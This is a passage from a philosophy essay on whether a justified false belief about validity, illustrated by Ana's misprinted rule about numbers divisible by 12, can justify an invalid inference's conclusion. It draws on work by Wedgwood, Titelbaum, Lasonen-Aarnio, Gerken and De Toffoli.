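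The problem gets worse with more premises. If someone has ten independent premises and a credence of 0.95 in each, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.6, and with fourteen premises it falls below 1/2. Ana's raffle is an extreme example. If exactly one of the 1,200 tickets will win, each ticket has a probability of 1,199/1,200 of losing. Someone might therefore be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, but she would be wrong to conclude that all of them will.

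Wedgwood (2012), in *Justified inference*, keeps a cautious version of premise 4 by treating belief as a matter of degree. When a rational person infers that two lottery tickets will both lose, she is slightly less confident of this than she is of each ticket losing. Her confidence in the conclusion depends on her confidence in the premises and on everything else she believes, including that some ticket will win. On this version, valid reasoning puts Ana in a position to have a rational degree of confidence in her conclusion, but that degree may be too low for outright belief.

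This is enough for Ana in most versions of the example. The improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' improbabilities, whether or not the premises are independent. Ana's premises have improbabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, so her conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.85. A probability of 0.95 is low for a statement in a good mathematics textbook. If the rule has a probability of 0.999 and the report has a probability of 0.99, her conclusion has a probability of about 0.99. If people are ever justified in believing what they infer from two uncertain premises, Ana has propositional justification for her conclusion, provided that premise 2 is true.

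### Whether Ana reasons from the rule

Premise 5 is clearly true if Ana uses the rule as a premise. She might reason that the square of her number is divisible by 12, that every number with such a square is divisible by 12, and that her number must therefore be divisible by 12. Her belief in both premises causes her to believe the conclusion, and the inference is valid.

But Ana may not think of the rule at all. People who have used a rule many times often go straight from the premise to the conclusion, as someone who reads "18:00" on a timetable concludes that the train leaves at six in the evening. If Ana does this, the rule guides her inference, but the report may be her only premise. If so, her inference is the original invalid one, and it isn't clear that she has based her conclusion on the rule.

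In logic, an enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. In *The many ways of the basing relation*, Moretti and Piazza (2019) use a related idea to explain how people can base a belief on premises they never consciously consider, or even believe. For example, Andrea glances at her watch and sees the little hand pointing to 3 and the big hand to 12. She immediately believes it is three o'clock, without first forming a belief about the hands. Her belief about the time seems justified, but she hasn't inferred it from another belief, and it isn't simply a report of what she sees.

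Terence's case is closer to Ana's. He knows that John and Jack are identical twins. His secretary calls to say that one of them is waiting, and he seems to remember that Jack flew to Sydney yesterday. Terence concludes at once that John is waiting. He never forms the belief that the visitor isn't Jack, though his memory disposes him to believe it.

To solve this, Moretti and Piazza allow inferences from claims that the person doesn't yet believe. On their definition, someone infers a conclusion from some premises if and only if she comes to believe it because the premises are true from her perspective and she takes the conclusion to follow from them together. A premise is true from her perspective if she believes it, or if an experience or memory disposes her to believe it. The inference is *plain* if she believes all the premises, *partly enthymematic* if she believes only some of them,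 and *fully enthymematic* if she believes none. Andrea's inference is fully enthymematic and Terence's is partly so.

Suppose Ana has never formed a belief in the general rule, but she remembers the textbook page, and this memory disposes her to believe the rule. When she hears the report, she immediately draws her conclusion, which she takes to follow from the report and the rule together. Her inference is partly enthymematic, like Terence's. Moretti and Piazza would count her conclusion as justified because her memory gives her good reason to believe the rule. If she already believed the rule and that belief influenced her inference without coming to mind, the inference would be plain, but they would still count her conclusion as justified.

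Their definition doesn't cover the case in which Ana takes her conclusion to follow from the report *alone*. The rule then explains why she takes the conclusion to follow, but it isn't one of her premises. It will be hard to tell when this is so. Moretti and Piazza suggest asking the person why she believes the conclusion. If her premises caused the belief, and she would cite both those premises and the fact that the conclusion follows from them, that suggests she made the inference. But if Ana says "because a number whose square is divisible by 12 is divisible by 12", she could be either stating a premise or explaining why she thinks the conclusion follows.

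If the rule isn't a premise, Ana may have a justification that she doesn't use. Federico Luzzi describes a case like this, which Ball and Blome-Tillmann discuss. Sam draws balls from a bag, putting each one back. All of them have been red, and one more red draw would be enough for her to know that the next ball will be red. She has already learned that a colleague drew a red ball from the same bag that morning, but it has slipped her mind. All her information together would be enough, but she reasons only from her own draws, so she doesn't know that the next ball will be red.

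What Sam has forgotten has no effect on her conclusion, though, whereas Ana's belief in the rule strongly affects hers. If Ana learned that the rule was false, she would give up her conclusion or become unsure of it. Ball and Blome-Tillmann use this kind of sensitivity as evidence that a tacit belief is one of a person's actual grounds, not just one available to her. The sensitivity can't show that the rule is a premise, since a belief that only guided Ana's step would have the same effect, but it does make it odd to say that she isn't using the rule.

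Ana's defender can argue in several ways that she uses the rule without reasoning from it. Chapman (2006), in *Logic and The Limits of Explanation*, argues that inferring is an act and that a belief can be the basis of an act. On this view, someone's belief that her inference is valid can be her reason for making it without being one of its premises. But Chapman's account can't show that Ana's conclusion is justified, because it requires the reasoner to *know* that the inference is valid. Her defender would have to replace knowledge with justified belief.

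Wedgwood's view needs no such change. He says that if it is rational for someone to be fairly confident that an argument preserves truth in the actual world, she can use that argument in rational inferences. Ana could then use the argument from the report to her conclusion without a second premise. For Wedgwood, accepting an argument means having some degree of confidence in its conclusion on the assumption that its premises are true. On the figures above, Ana's confidence on that assumption should be 0.8775 ÷ 0.9 = 0.975. Since her confidence in the report is 0.9, her confidence in the conclusion is 0.8775, the same as if the rule were a premise.

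This suggests that whether the rule is a premise matters less than it first seemed. Ana's evidence supports her conclusion equally well whether or not the rule is a premise, and her belief in the rule has the same effect on what she believes. A strict causal theorist could count the rule among her bases, as McCain's theory seems to. Premise 5 fails only if an inferred belief must be based on premises alone, and nobody who thinks justification requires linking beliefs should accept that restriction.

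Moretti and Piazza's internalism would allow an even quicker answer, because they say that a premise can give someone inferential justification for a conclusion even if the conclusion only appears to her to follow from it. Ana's conclusion would then be justified whether or not the rule is one of her premises. But the textbook would be unnecessary, because the conclusion also appears to follow in the seeming version. The five-premise argument is more cautious, since it requires Ana to be justified in believing the rule.

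### Unjustified linking beliefs

Suppose that Ana believes the rule only because she likes the number 12 and wants it to have special properties. She may be as confident as in the textbook version, but her evidence no longer warrants that confidence. The *r* in the calculation is the credence her evidence warrants, not the credence she has. If her evidence gives her no reason to believe the rule, her warranted credence in the conclusion stays at 0.45.

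This agrees with a principle that Murphy (2015), in *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief*, finds in the work of many epistemologists. The principle is that a belief is justified by inference only if all the beliefs from which the person essentially inferred it are justified. Robert Audi, for example, thinks that inference can extend the justification people already have, but can't create justification where there is none.

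Murphy himself rejects the principle because of cases like Fred's. Fred remembers that he is meeting Mary next Wednesday at noon. He knows that his memory for days and times is poor, so he isn't justified in believing that the meeting is then. But he also knows that when he works out the *week* of a meeting from such a memory, he is nearly always right. He infers that he is meeting Mary sometime next week, and Murphy argues that this conclusion is justified even though the belief he inferred it from isn't. According to Murphy, an unjustified belief can sometimes pass on justification, in this case from Fred's original memory.

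If Murphy is right, an unjustified belief in Ana's rule might be harmless in some inferences. She might know from experience that when she half-remembers a rule about squares, she often gets the exact number wrong but is nearly always right about whether the ticket number is even. She could then be justified in concluding that her number is even. But Fred's conclusion is justified only because it is much less precise than his premise, whereas Ana's actual conclusion depends on the exact rule and is as doubtful as the rule. Fred's justification also depends on a justified belief about his own track record.

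### The step from the enlarged premises

A justified belief can also fail to help if Ana reasons badly with it. Suppose the textbook states only the converse of her rule, that if a number is divisible by 12, then so is its square. This is true, and Ana is justified in believing it. She combines it with her friend's report and, confusing the conditional with its converse, concludes that her number is divisible by 12. Both premises are true and justified, but together they support her conclusion no better than the report does alone, because every number divisible by 6 also has a square divisible by 12.

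Suppose next that another misprint in a normally reliable logic book persuades her that this pattern of reasoning is valid. She can add the belief that if the report and the converse rule are both true, her number is divisible by 12. Her enlarged argument is valid, and if the new belief is justified, it may support her conclusion as the original rule did. But this helps only if she draws her conclusion correctly from the enlarged premises. If she makes another mistake there, adding another belief would only start Carroll's regress, so she eventually has to make an inference that is good in its own right.

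Like Boghossian, Wedgwood thinks people can rationally follow some basic rules of deduction, such as modus ponens, without any belief about them. He also holds that whether an inference is rational depends on what sort of mental process it really is, not on what the person believes about it. In one of his examples, someone reasons well after taking a drug that she knows had an 80% chance of making her reason fallaciously. Wedgwood thinks her inference is still rational. If he is right, presumably a person who reasons badly can't make her reasoning good just by having evidence that it is. This is compatible with what he says about arguments that people rationally believe to preserve truth, because such a belief can give Ana another argument to use but can't ensure that she uses it competently.

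### Whether a different inference does the justifying

An opponent could accept all five premises and still say that they don't answer the original question. Ana inferred her conclusion from the report alone, and that inference is invalid. The five-premise argument concerns an inference from the report *and the rule*, which is valid. So if her conclusion is justified, it is because she has a good argument with a false premise, and the invalid inference does not help justify it.

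The opponent is right that the invalid inference hasn't become any better. Someone who heard the report but had no reason to believe the rule would be wrong to copy her inference. But the question was whether believing an inference is valid can justify its *conclusion*, and both inferences have the same conclusion. If an argument that includes her belief in the rule justifies that conclusion, then the belief helps to justify it, and the conclusion would not be justified without the belief.

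The objection is harder to answer when the rule only guides Ana's step, because she then makes the invalid inference and not the valid one. The opponent can say that the valid inference explains at most why her conclusion *would* be justified if she drew it that way. Her defender has to agree with Wedgwood that a rational belief about an argument can make it rational to use that argument. This claim is more controversial than premise 4 because it allows someone to reach a justified belief by an invalid step.

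Either way, beliefs about validity have no special power on this answer. Ana's belief in the rule supports her conclusion in the same way that a justified false belief about the ticket would, such as the belief that her friend read out its number as 24. It can do this only if people can be justified in holding false beliefs about arithmetic and logic, as they can about tickets, so the case for Ana depends mainly on premise 2.

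## Whether a false belief about validity can itself be justified

Anyone defending Ana still has to show that she can be justified in believing her rule even though it could not have been true. Some philosophers think people can have good but misleading evidence for a claim like this, as they can for a claim about the weather. Others think a mistake about what follows from what is always a failure to reason well, however trustworthy the person's sources seem.

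### Testimony, examples and past success

Suppose Carla learned the correct rule from a copy of Ana's textbook without the misprint. Neither she nor Ana has tried to prove or test what she read. If the book justifies Carla's belief, it seems to justify Ana's too, since they trusted the same author and publisher for the same reasons. And if Carla's belief isn't justified, then most people probably aren't justified in believing much of the mathematics they rely on, because few have proved much of it.

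Examples can mislead too. Suppose Ana has no textbook but knows that the rule is correct with 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 or 10 in place of 12, and concludes that it is correct for 12 as well. The rule fails for 12, as it does for 4, 8 and 9, because each has a repeated prime factor. Trying 4 would have shown her that the rule can fail, because the square of 2 is divisible by 4 but 2 is not. But if she picked six different divisors at random from 2 to 11, she had only a 1 in 30 chance of missing all three of 4, 8 and 9, so her test was a good one that happened to give the wrong result.

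A person's past success can also be evidence. Sturgeon (2022), in *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness*, describes someone who believes that Texas is bigger than Germany but has forgotten why. She comes from a proud Texas family that constantly talks about the state and checks its claims online. This background shows that what she believes about Texas is probably true, though not that Texas is big, and Sturgeon thinks that is enough to make her belief rational. Similarly, if Ana has usually been right about which rules of arithmetic are correct, the fact that a rule seems obvious to her is some evidence for it, even in the seeming version. Ana would lose this support if she learned that her record came from a different sort of problem, just as the Texan would if she learned that her family never checks what it says about Germany.

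### Logical omniscience

Probability theory seems to count against all three kinds of evidence, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every logical falsehood a probability of 0. To see why, imagine spreading a total probability of 1 over all the ways things could be. The probability of a claim is the total for the cases in which it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, and a logical falsehood in none. If arithmetic is also the same in every case, Ana's rule is true in none of them, so its probability is 0. The textbook can't change this:

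P(rule | textbook) = P(rule and textbook) ÷ P(textbook) = 0 ÷ P(textbook) = 0

Logical omniscience is the requirement to be certain of every logical truth. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum discusses four objections to it. First, there are infinitely many logical truths, and nobody can have a view about all of them. Second, some are too complicated for people to recognize. Third, rationality seems to concern how beliefs fit together, not which particular claims to accept. Fourth, it seems arbitrary to treat logic differently from other subjects. Garber thought that not knowing the first prime number above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Titelbaum thinks the requirement can meet the first two objections if it is limited to claims that a person has considered and that are obvious enough to her.

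The requirement was never meant to describe people realistically. It follows from the principle that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something it entails, and that principle is hard to give up. It would be odd, for example, to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In classical logic every claim entails every logical truth, so nobody should be more confident of anything than of a logical truth.

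Garber and Eells built weaker systems, in which people can be uncertain of some logical truths. One way is to represent a complex sentence by a single letter, so that the system ignores its structure. For example, A might stand for "all humans are mortal" and S for "the human Socrates is mortal". Someone can then have a credence of only 1 − *c* that if A is true, so is S. But her credence in A can then exceed her credence in S by as much as *c*, which is the kind of incoherence that probability theory was supposed to exclude. Titelbaum points out that weakening logical omniscience always has drawbacks like this, and that removing it entirely means giving up every requirement of consistency. Even Garber and Eells require certainty about the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

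A system like Garber's makes sense of the earlier calculation, in which Ana's evidence warranted a credence of 0.95 in her rule. Representing the rule by a single letter hides both that the rule is impossible and that the report and the rule together entail her conclusion, so we have to add the entailment as a separate assumption.

This shows that a credence of 0.95 can be coherent in a weaker sense, but not that it is reasonable. If people are responsible only for what is obvious enough to them, it matters that Ana could have refuted her rule in seconds by trying 6. Titelbaum thinks some logical mistakes are too well hidden to count as irrational, while others are so blatant that we would suspect the person of using words in an unusual way. He says there must be mistakes in between that are simply irrational. Ana's may be one of them if she believes the rule only because it seems obvious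 to her. That is harder to say if she read the rule in a textbook, since sensible readers don't test everything a good textbook says. She would also be easier to defend if the smallest counterexample had hundreds of digits.

### Titelbaum's fixed point thesis

Titelbaum argues that no evidence can make it rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. His fixed point thesis is that "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis covers only mistakes that a person could in principle correct by thought alone, so someone who misreads a requirement of rationality that a friend has written on a napkin need not be irrational.

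His argument starts from what he calls the Akratic Principle, that it is never rational to have a belief or intention while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose that rationality requires Jo to believe P, but also permits her to believe that it forbids her to believe P. Then some perfectly rational set of beliefs for Jo includes this second belief. But the set either leaves out P, which rationality requires her to believe, or includes P and so violates the Akratic Principle. Either way the set isn't perfectly rational, so rationality can't permit the second belief.

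This result covers only people who think rationality forbids something that it currently requires of them. To extend it, Titelbaum considers the rule that people should believe what authorities tell them. An authority might say that it is irrational to believe anything on an authority's word. Anyone who accepted this on the authority's word would violate the Akratic Principle, so the rule needs an exception.

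Titelbaum concludes that the exception must cover every claim that conflicts with the truth about what rationality requires, because exempting only claims that contradict the rule itself isn't enough. Suppose someone can see that she has hands, and an authority tells her that either she has no hands or it is irrational to believe authorities. This doesn't contradict the rule, but together with what she sees it entails that it is irrational to believe authorities, which does contradict it. Titelbaum considers exempting only claims about a person's own current situation, but finds this ad hoc, because whatever stops testimony from justifying mistakes about one's own situation should also stop it from justifying mistakes about other people's.

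One of Titelbaum's examples is very close to textbook Ana. Jane believes that it is not the case that either p or q is false, and she also believes that q is false. These beliefs are inconsistent, but a respected logic teacher once wrote the wrong thing on the board, and so Jane came to believe that it is rational to combine them. Titelbaum denies that the teacher's word makes the combination rational for her. The teacher told her that it had been acceptable all along, not that it became acceptable when he endorsed it, so she is wrong about what rationality requires of people who never met him. Titelbaum also denies that the teacher's word makes her view of the combination rational but not the combination itself, because it would then be rational for her to violate the Akratic Principle.

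### From rational requirements to validity

Ana's rule is about numbers, not about what is rational, so an opponent needs two more claims to apply the fixed point thesis to it. The first is that if one claim entails another, it is irrational to be more confident of the first than of the second. The other is that if Ana can rationally believe her rule, she can also rationally draw the obvious consequence that nobody should be more confident that a number's square is divisible by 12 than that the number is. That consequence is a mistake about what rationality requires, because before her friend speaks, Ana should be twice as confident that the square of her ticket number is divisible by 12 as that the number itself is, since twice as many tickets fit the first description. If the fixed point thesis is true, she can't rationally believe the consequence, so she can't rationally believe the rule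 either.

Philosophers dispute the first claim. Schechter thinks there must be some connection between validity and how we ought to reason, but says it is hard to state one without counterexamples. The version about confidence follows from the laws of probability, but people who accept a weaker system like Garber's have given it up for some entailments.

The second claim is difficult for Titelbaum in particular. He applies his exception to every rule of rationality, including the rule that people should believe what their beliefs entail. So it might be rational for Ana to believe her rule but not what it implies about rationality. Titelbaum seems to think the two beliefs must be either both rational or both irrational. He imagines Greg has solved an arithmetic problem correctly, and a thousand better mathematicians tell him that his evidence entails the opposite answer. According to Titelbaum,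 if they convinced Greg of this, they would also convince him that he should have believed the opposite answer from the start, so it is irrational for him to agree with them. Greg would naturally draw both conclusions, but it doesn't follow that they must be rational or irrational together.

Ana's rule would follow more directly from Titelbaum's view if everyone had a justification for *every* truth that thought alone can establish, and no evidence could outweigh that justification. Titelbaum mentions this possibility but does not defend it.

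### Field's reply

Field (2017) presents the issue as a conflict between three attractive claims: the requirements of rationality apply to everyone, one of those requirements is a version of the Akratic Principle, and people can make rational mistakes about anything, including rationality. If all three are true, someone with misleading evidence about rationality faces requirements that she can't meet together. Titelbaum avoids this by rejecting the third claim, but *It's OK to Make Mistakes* argues that Titelbaum hasn't given a good enough reason for rejecting it.

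She mainly criticizes his explanation of why evidence can't support such mistakes. He suggests that everyone has a justification, available through reflection, for the truth about what rationality requires in their situation, and that no empirical evidence can outweigh it. Field replies that philosophers who believe in this sort of justification usually think evidence *can* defeat it. Simple laws of logic might be too obvious to doubt, but what rationality requires depends on a person's situation and is often much less obvious.

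This is a good objection to the explanation, but Titelbaum says only that the explanation is the most obvious one available, and the argument about Jo doesn't use it. Field's more important point is that if the Akratic Principle implies that a mistake about rationality couldn't be reasonable even if a thousand experts endorsed it, we might reject the principle rather than accept the implication. She doesn't say whether we should.

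An example from Timothy Williamson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives some independent reason to doubt the principle. Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand points to 20. She can't see its exact position, so she should be most confident that it points to 20 but also take 19 and 21 seriously. She can work out that her confidence in 20 is right if the hand is at 20, and too high if it is at 19 or 21. She should therefore have a level of confidence that she thinks may well be too high and can't be too low. Titelbaum sets such cases aside because Chloe is unsure what her evidence is, not what a given body of evidence requires. That seems fair, since textbook Ana knows exactly what her evidence is.

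### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is evidence about the quality of a person's own reasoning, or about what her other evidence supports. David Christensen and others have studied cases in which someone reasons correctly and then gets evidence that she may not have. In one of these, Aisha is flying a small plane and correctly calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. At this altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time.

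It would be reckless for Aisha to set off across the ocean, and many philosophers think she should no longer be confident that she has enough fuel. But her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Christensen points out that someone on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt the calculation. He also thinks Aisha has to set aside some of her own reasoning. Otherwise she could argue that the readings show she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that the altitude must therefore not have affected her.

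The case is especially puzzling if the gauge readings entail that Aisha has enough fuel. They still entail it after she looks at the altimeter, so in standard probability theory her conclusion has a probability of 1 given her evidence before and after she looks. The problem about Ana's rule is similar, because the theory keeps the probability of an impossible claim at 0 whatever the evidence. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that the textbook can't justify Ana's belief should, to be consistent, also say that Aisha has no reason to doubt her conclusion.

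### Whether misleading evidence can create justification

Suppose Ana had concluded only that her number is divisible by 6, which does follow from her friend's report. She then reads in a reputable textbook that it doesn't follow, which is another misprint. Like Aisha, she seems to lose her justification. If misleading evidence that a valid step is invalid can remove justification, can misleading evidence that an invalid step is valid create it?

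The answer depends on why justification is lost in the first case. One explanation is that people's confidence should match their best estimate of what confidence is rational. Christensen discusses a principle of this kind called Rational Reflection. If Aisha thinks it equally likely that she should be 99% confident of having enough fuel and that she should be 1% confident, her confidence should be the average:

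0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The same principle raises Ana's confidence in her original conclusion. Suppose she is certain of her friend's report. She thinks it 95% likely that the report entails her conclusion, in which case she should be certain of it, and 5% likely that it doesn't, in which case she should be 50% confident. Her confidence should then be:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

Treating the rule as something Ana learned from the book gave this same figure for her confidence in the conclusion, assuming that the report is true. Chloe's clock is a counterexample to Rational Reflection as it stands, but Adam Elga's revised version still allows confidence to move in either direction.

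A different explanation allows misleading evidence about someone's reasoning to take away her justification but not to provide it. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that anyone who believes in this kind of defeat needs two separate conditions on rational belief. The person must have formed the belief by correct rules, or at least not against them, and she must lack evidence that the belief is flawed. Misleading evidence can make her fail the second. Evidence that her reasoning was good can help her meet the second condition but can't make her meet the first. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't use the two conditions to argue for this asymmetry, but they would explain it.

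The Akratic Principle also supports an asymmetry. Aisha violates the principle if she stays confident while believing that her confidence is irrational. Ana complies with it if she believes her conclusion and believes that it is rational to do so, but complying doesn't by itself give her a good reason to believe the conclusion.

These grounds count against Ana only if she has broken a correct rule. If she trusted a reputable textbook and then applied what she read in it to her friend's report, it isn't clear that she has. The grounds count more strongly against her in the version where she infers her conclusion from the report alone and relies on the textbook only for assurance that this is a good inference.

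Another worry is that letting a false belief about validity create justification would excuse mistakes too easily. Thomas Kelly raises a version of this about defeat. He argues that if higher-order evidence requires people to ignore their original evidence, then someone who reasoned terribly and later adjusted her confidence would have all her earlier mistakes forgiven. Christensen answers that she may have responded correctly to part of her evidence, but that someone who got every step right is still more rational. A defender of Ana could likewise say that Ana's belief is justified but not ideal.

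Titelbaum accepts that the two cases must be treated alike but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a hundred experts could make it rational for Greg to give up his correct answer, a thousand could make it rational for him to accept the wrong one. He thinks the second is impossible, so he denies the first too. This avoids an arbitrary line between a hundred experts and a thousand, but it means Greg should ignore all of them.

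### Doubts about defeat

Lasonen-Aarnio doubts for a different reason that Aisha loses her justification. Suppose Aisha follows a correct rule that requires her to believe P in her circumstances. She then gets misleading evidence that she reasoned badly, but the rule still requires her to believe P. Modus ponens, for example, has no exception for people who have heard that it is invalid. If the new evidence also means she should stop believing P, correct rules require her both to believe it and not to.

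We could add an exception to the rule, but the reasoner might get evidence that she had misapplied the amended rule. We could rank the rules, with the one about defeat on top, but she might get evidence against that one as well. The remaining option is a single enormous rule that specifies the right response to every possible situation and that no evidence can defeat. Lasonen-Aarnio finds this unappealing too, and if one rule can be immune to defeat, it is unclear why modus ponens can't be. She concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has strong evidence that it isn't. Skipper replies to her in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*. Conee also replies, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, and argues that some theories of defeat escape her main argument.

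Her conclusion leads to a problem of its own. Sophie Horowitz asks us to imagine that Aisha makes many such flights and keeps trusting her calculations. Each time, she could note that she had enough fuel and that she had concluded this. She would soon have a perfect record, from which she could infer that altitude doesn't affect her. This is clearly a bad way to find out whether she has hypoxia.

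If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, the argument from symmetry can't help Ana, because misleading evidence about a good inference doesn't remove justification. But her view doesn't imply that Ana's belief in the rule is unjustified. Philosophers who agree with her often say that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel and also doubt that her evidence supports this confidence. On this view, evidence about a person's reasoning affects what she should believe about that reasoning, but not about the world. The textbook could then justify Ana in believing that her inference is valid without justifying her conclusion. However, the rule printed in the book is about numbers, not Ana's reasoning, so even on this view it may be part of her evidence about the ticket.

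## Whether deductive reasoning must be valid to justify its conclusion

In the textbook version, Ana's defender can treat the rule as an extra premise, which turns her invalid inference into a valid one. This doesn't help much in the seeming version, where she believes the rule only because it seems obvious. If that isn't a good enough reason, she isn't justified in believing the extra premise. Her conclusion can then be justified only if an invalid step can sometimes justify a conclusion by itself.

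### The validity requirement

Many philosophers assume that deductive reasoning from justified premises justifies its conclusion only if the reasoning is valid. "Deductive" here covers any reasoning in which the person takes her premises to guarantee her conclusion, whether or not they do. Mikkel Gerken calls this assumption the validity requirement and argues against it in his 2013 book, *Epistemic Reasoning and the Mental*. Madison's review of the book, which has the same title, quotes Gerken's formulation. Gerken writes of "warrant" rather than justification, but he means a kind of rationality that a false belief can have, so the difference doesn't matter here.

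The usual argument for requiring validity is that reasoning that doesn't preserve truth can reach a true conclusion only by luck, and a belief that is true only by luck isn't justified. Ana seems to be lucky in this way if she holds ticket 24, because the same reasoning would have led her to a false conclusion if she had held ticket 18. Gerken accepts that justification excludes this sort of luck, but he thinks invalid reasoning can reach the truth without it.

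### Peter's apples

Gerken's main example depends on content externalism, which Gerken calls anti-individualism. On this view, what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings, not just on what is going on inside them. Hilary Putnam argued for the view by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. It looks and behaves like water, and the people there call it "water". But because they have never come across water, when they are thirsty they think about this other liquid instead, even if their brains are in the same state as those of thirsty people on Earth.

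Peter grew up on Earth and remembers that some apples are red. Someone then moves him, without his noticing, to a planet that has no apples but has a fruit that anyone from Earth would mistake for them. After he has lived there for a while, his new thoughts are about the local fruit, and he comes to believe that all of it is sweet. His old belief is still about apples. He puts the two beliefs together:

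1. Some apples are red.
2. All twin apples are sweet.
3. So something is both red and sweet.

The argument seems valid to Peter because he would use the word "apples" in both premises. It would be valid if he were thinking of the same fruit throughout, but he isn't, so he equivocates. If every apple were red and sour, every twin apple were green and sweet, and nothing else were both red and sweet, his premises would be true and his conclusion false.

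Gerken thinks Peter is still justified in believing that something is both red and sweet. Peter has good reason to believe both premises, and he couldn't discover his mistake by thinking harder. De Sá Pereira takes an even stronger view of cases in which someone unknowingly moves between such environments, concluding that reasoners are blind to the reasoning they perform.

Adding the rule as a premise repairs Ana's argument, but Peter's would be hard to repair this way. His missing premise is that apples and twin apples are the same fruit. But Peter has never distinguished them, so if he tried to think this, he would probably just think that apples are apples.

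Someone who wants to keep the validity requirement can reply that Peter isn't justified or that he doesn't equivocate. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) considers the second reply using a less fanciful example. Suzy grew up partly in the United States and partly in Australia, at a time when Australians used "billion" for a million million. She doesn't know exactly how much a billion is, but she intends to use the word as the people around her do. In Australia, she reads that the US national debt is $13 billion. In the United States, where a billion is a thousand million, she reads that Bill Gates has $53 billion. Both reports are true, and she concludes that Gates could pay off the debt.

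According to content externalism, what Suzy believes depends on how the people around her use the word "billion". Content externalists therefore cannot say that she means the same thing by it both times just because she reasons as if she did. That reading would make her reasoning valid, though one of her premises would be false. So they have to choose between the validity requirement and the judgment that people like Peter are justified.

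### Reasoning that would normally be valid

Gerken replaces validity with what he calls legitimacy. On his view, deductive reasoning can justify its conclusion only if the person exercises a safe reasoning competence. Her competence is safe if and only if she would have reasoned validly had she exercised it in normal circumstances.

Peter meets this condition. If he had stayed on Earth and reasoned the same way, both his premises would have been about apples, and his reasoning would have been valid. Gerken also denies that Peter's conclusion is true only by luck, because Peter's way of reasoning normally preserves truth, even though it didn't this time.

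Madison largely accepts Gerken's case against the validity requirement but doubts Gerken's replacement. He first asks why justification should exclude luck. Gerken's example is Paul, who believes whatever he reads in the *National Enquirer*'s horoscope, including that life will evolve on Mars by 2064. All the predictions come true, but Paul's beliefs aren't justified. Gerken says this is because they are true by accident. Madison replies that horoscopes are *notoriously* unreliable. Paul knows this or ought to, so he has a defeater, and we can explain why his beliefs are unjustified without mentioning luck.

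A better example would be someone who reaches the truth by luck and has no reason to distrust her method. Ana might be such a person in the seeming version if she holds ticket 24, but philosophers disagree about whether she is justified, so her case can't settle the question. Madison also points out that Gerken allows that beliefs in Gettier cases can be justified, although they are true by luck. Gerken could therefore say that only knowledge excludes luck.

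Madison's other objection is that normal circumstances are very hard to define. They can't just be the surroundings that determine what a person's thoughts are about, because people suffer from illusions there too, as Gerken recognizes. But Gerken thinks a person's circumstances are normal in general only if she is in her normal environment. Madison imagines an astronaut who crashes on a planet where no human life ever evolved, but which has real water, apples and aluminum. This isn't the astronaut's normal environment, but he can easily know that there are apples to eat, so his circumstances seem normal in the relevant sense.

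This looks like a good counterexample. Gerken could drop the condition and rely on our intuitive grasp of clear cases of normality, but then it is less clear what his theory implies about unusual cases. Madison adds that we can tell that modus ponens justifies conclusions without first finding out whether it is safe in normal environments.

### Ordinary mistakes in reasoning

Gerken's replacement doesn't seem to help Ana in the seeming version. Nothing unusual has happened to her, so her circumstances are presumably already normal. She wouldn't do better anywhere else either, because 6 is a counterexample to her rule everywhere.

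The textbook version is different if a misprint counts as an abnormal circumstance. If the printer had followed the manuscript, Ana's habit of applying what good textbooks teach would have led her to conclude only that her number is divisible by 6, which does follow from the report. Her competence might then be safe, and her conclusion could be justified even if the rule guides her inference without being one of her premises. But this works only if we describe her competence broadly, rather than as just the ability to apply the rule for 12, which is a problem Goldman's theory also faced.

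Peter makes no mistake that better logical skills would have prevented, so his case doesn't show whether people can be justified when they make ordinary mistakes. De Toffoli (2025) argues in *Mathematical Justification without Proof* that they sometimes can. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. He had worked carefully, and his reviewers found nothing wrong. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found a counterexample to one of the cases in Kempe's argument. Kempe's conclusion was true, but mathematicians took about a century to prove it. De Toffoli thinks Kempe was justified in believing it on the basis of his fallacious argument.

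De Toffoli contrasts Kempe with two imaginary mathematicians who believe the same theorem because of a perfunctory argument full of glaring mistakes. Mr. Absent is careless. Ms. Acid is normally meticulous, but a jealous rival has secretly drugged her. De Toffoli says both beliefs are unjustified, but that Mr. Absent is to blame for his and Ms. Acid has an excuse. She suggests that to justify its conclusion, a mathematical argument should meet the standards of a mathematical community in good epistemic standing, and Kempe's did.

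A defender of the validity requirement can say that Kempe, too, merely had an excuse. De Toffoli replies that his work was exemplary, which is more than excusable. She also argues that we need the notions of both justification and excuse to distinguish the three mathematicians. But she notes that her opponent could say that Kempe has an excuse, that Ms. Acid is exempt from criticism because the drug impaired her ability to reason, and that Mr. Absent is neither excused nor exempt.

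Her strongest reply comes from the history of mathematics. Some of Euclid's proofs depend on diagrams or visual imagination as well as his axioms. For example, Euclid had no axiom that a line entering a triangle through one side must leave through another. Moritz Pasch introduced one in the 19th century. If only proofs that meet modern standards can justify belief, then no proof before the late 19th century justified anyone in believing a theorem. Mathematicians may raise their standards again, so the same could be true of proofs today.

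This is a good argument that incomplete proofs can justify their conclusions, but it gives less support to the claim about Kempe. We can complete Euclid's proofs by stating what he took for granted, whereas Kempe's argument contains a mistake that no such addition would correct.

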